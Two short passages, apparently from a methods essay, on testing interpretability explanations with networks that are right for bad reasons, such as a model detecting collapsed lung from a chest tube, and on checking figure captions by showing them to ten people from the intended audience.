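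The test cases should include networks that are right for bad reasons. Baer and colleagues point out that an explanation can describe a model accurately and still be wrong about the task when the model relies on a false cue. They suggest varying the correctness of the model and of the explanation separately. If a network detects a collapsed lung from a chest tube, a doctor should be able to say that the network relied on the tube and that this is a poor basis for the diagnosis.

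Running a 400-person experiment for every published figure is impractical, but authors can test whether readers understand a figure by showing it with its caption to ten people from the intended audience and asking what it refers to. The choices should be the correct answer, two plausible alternatives and "none of these". If all ten people are right, the true success rate is probably above 69%. If several choose the same wrong answer, the caption needs to rule it out. A causal claim about a single figure still needs an intervention with a control.
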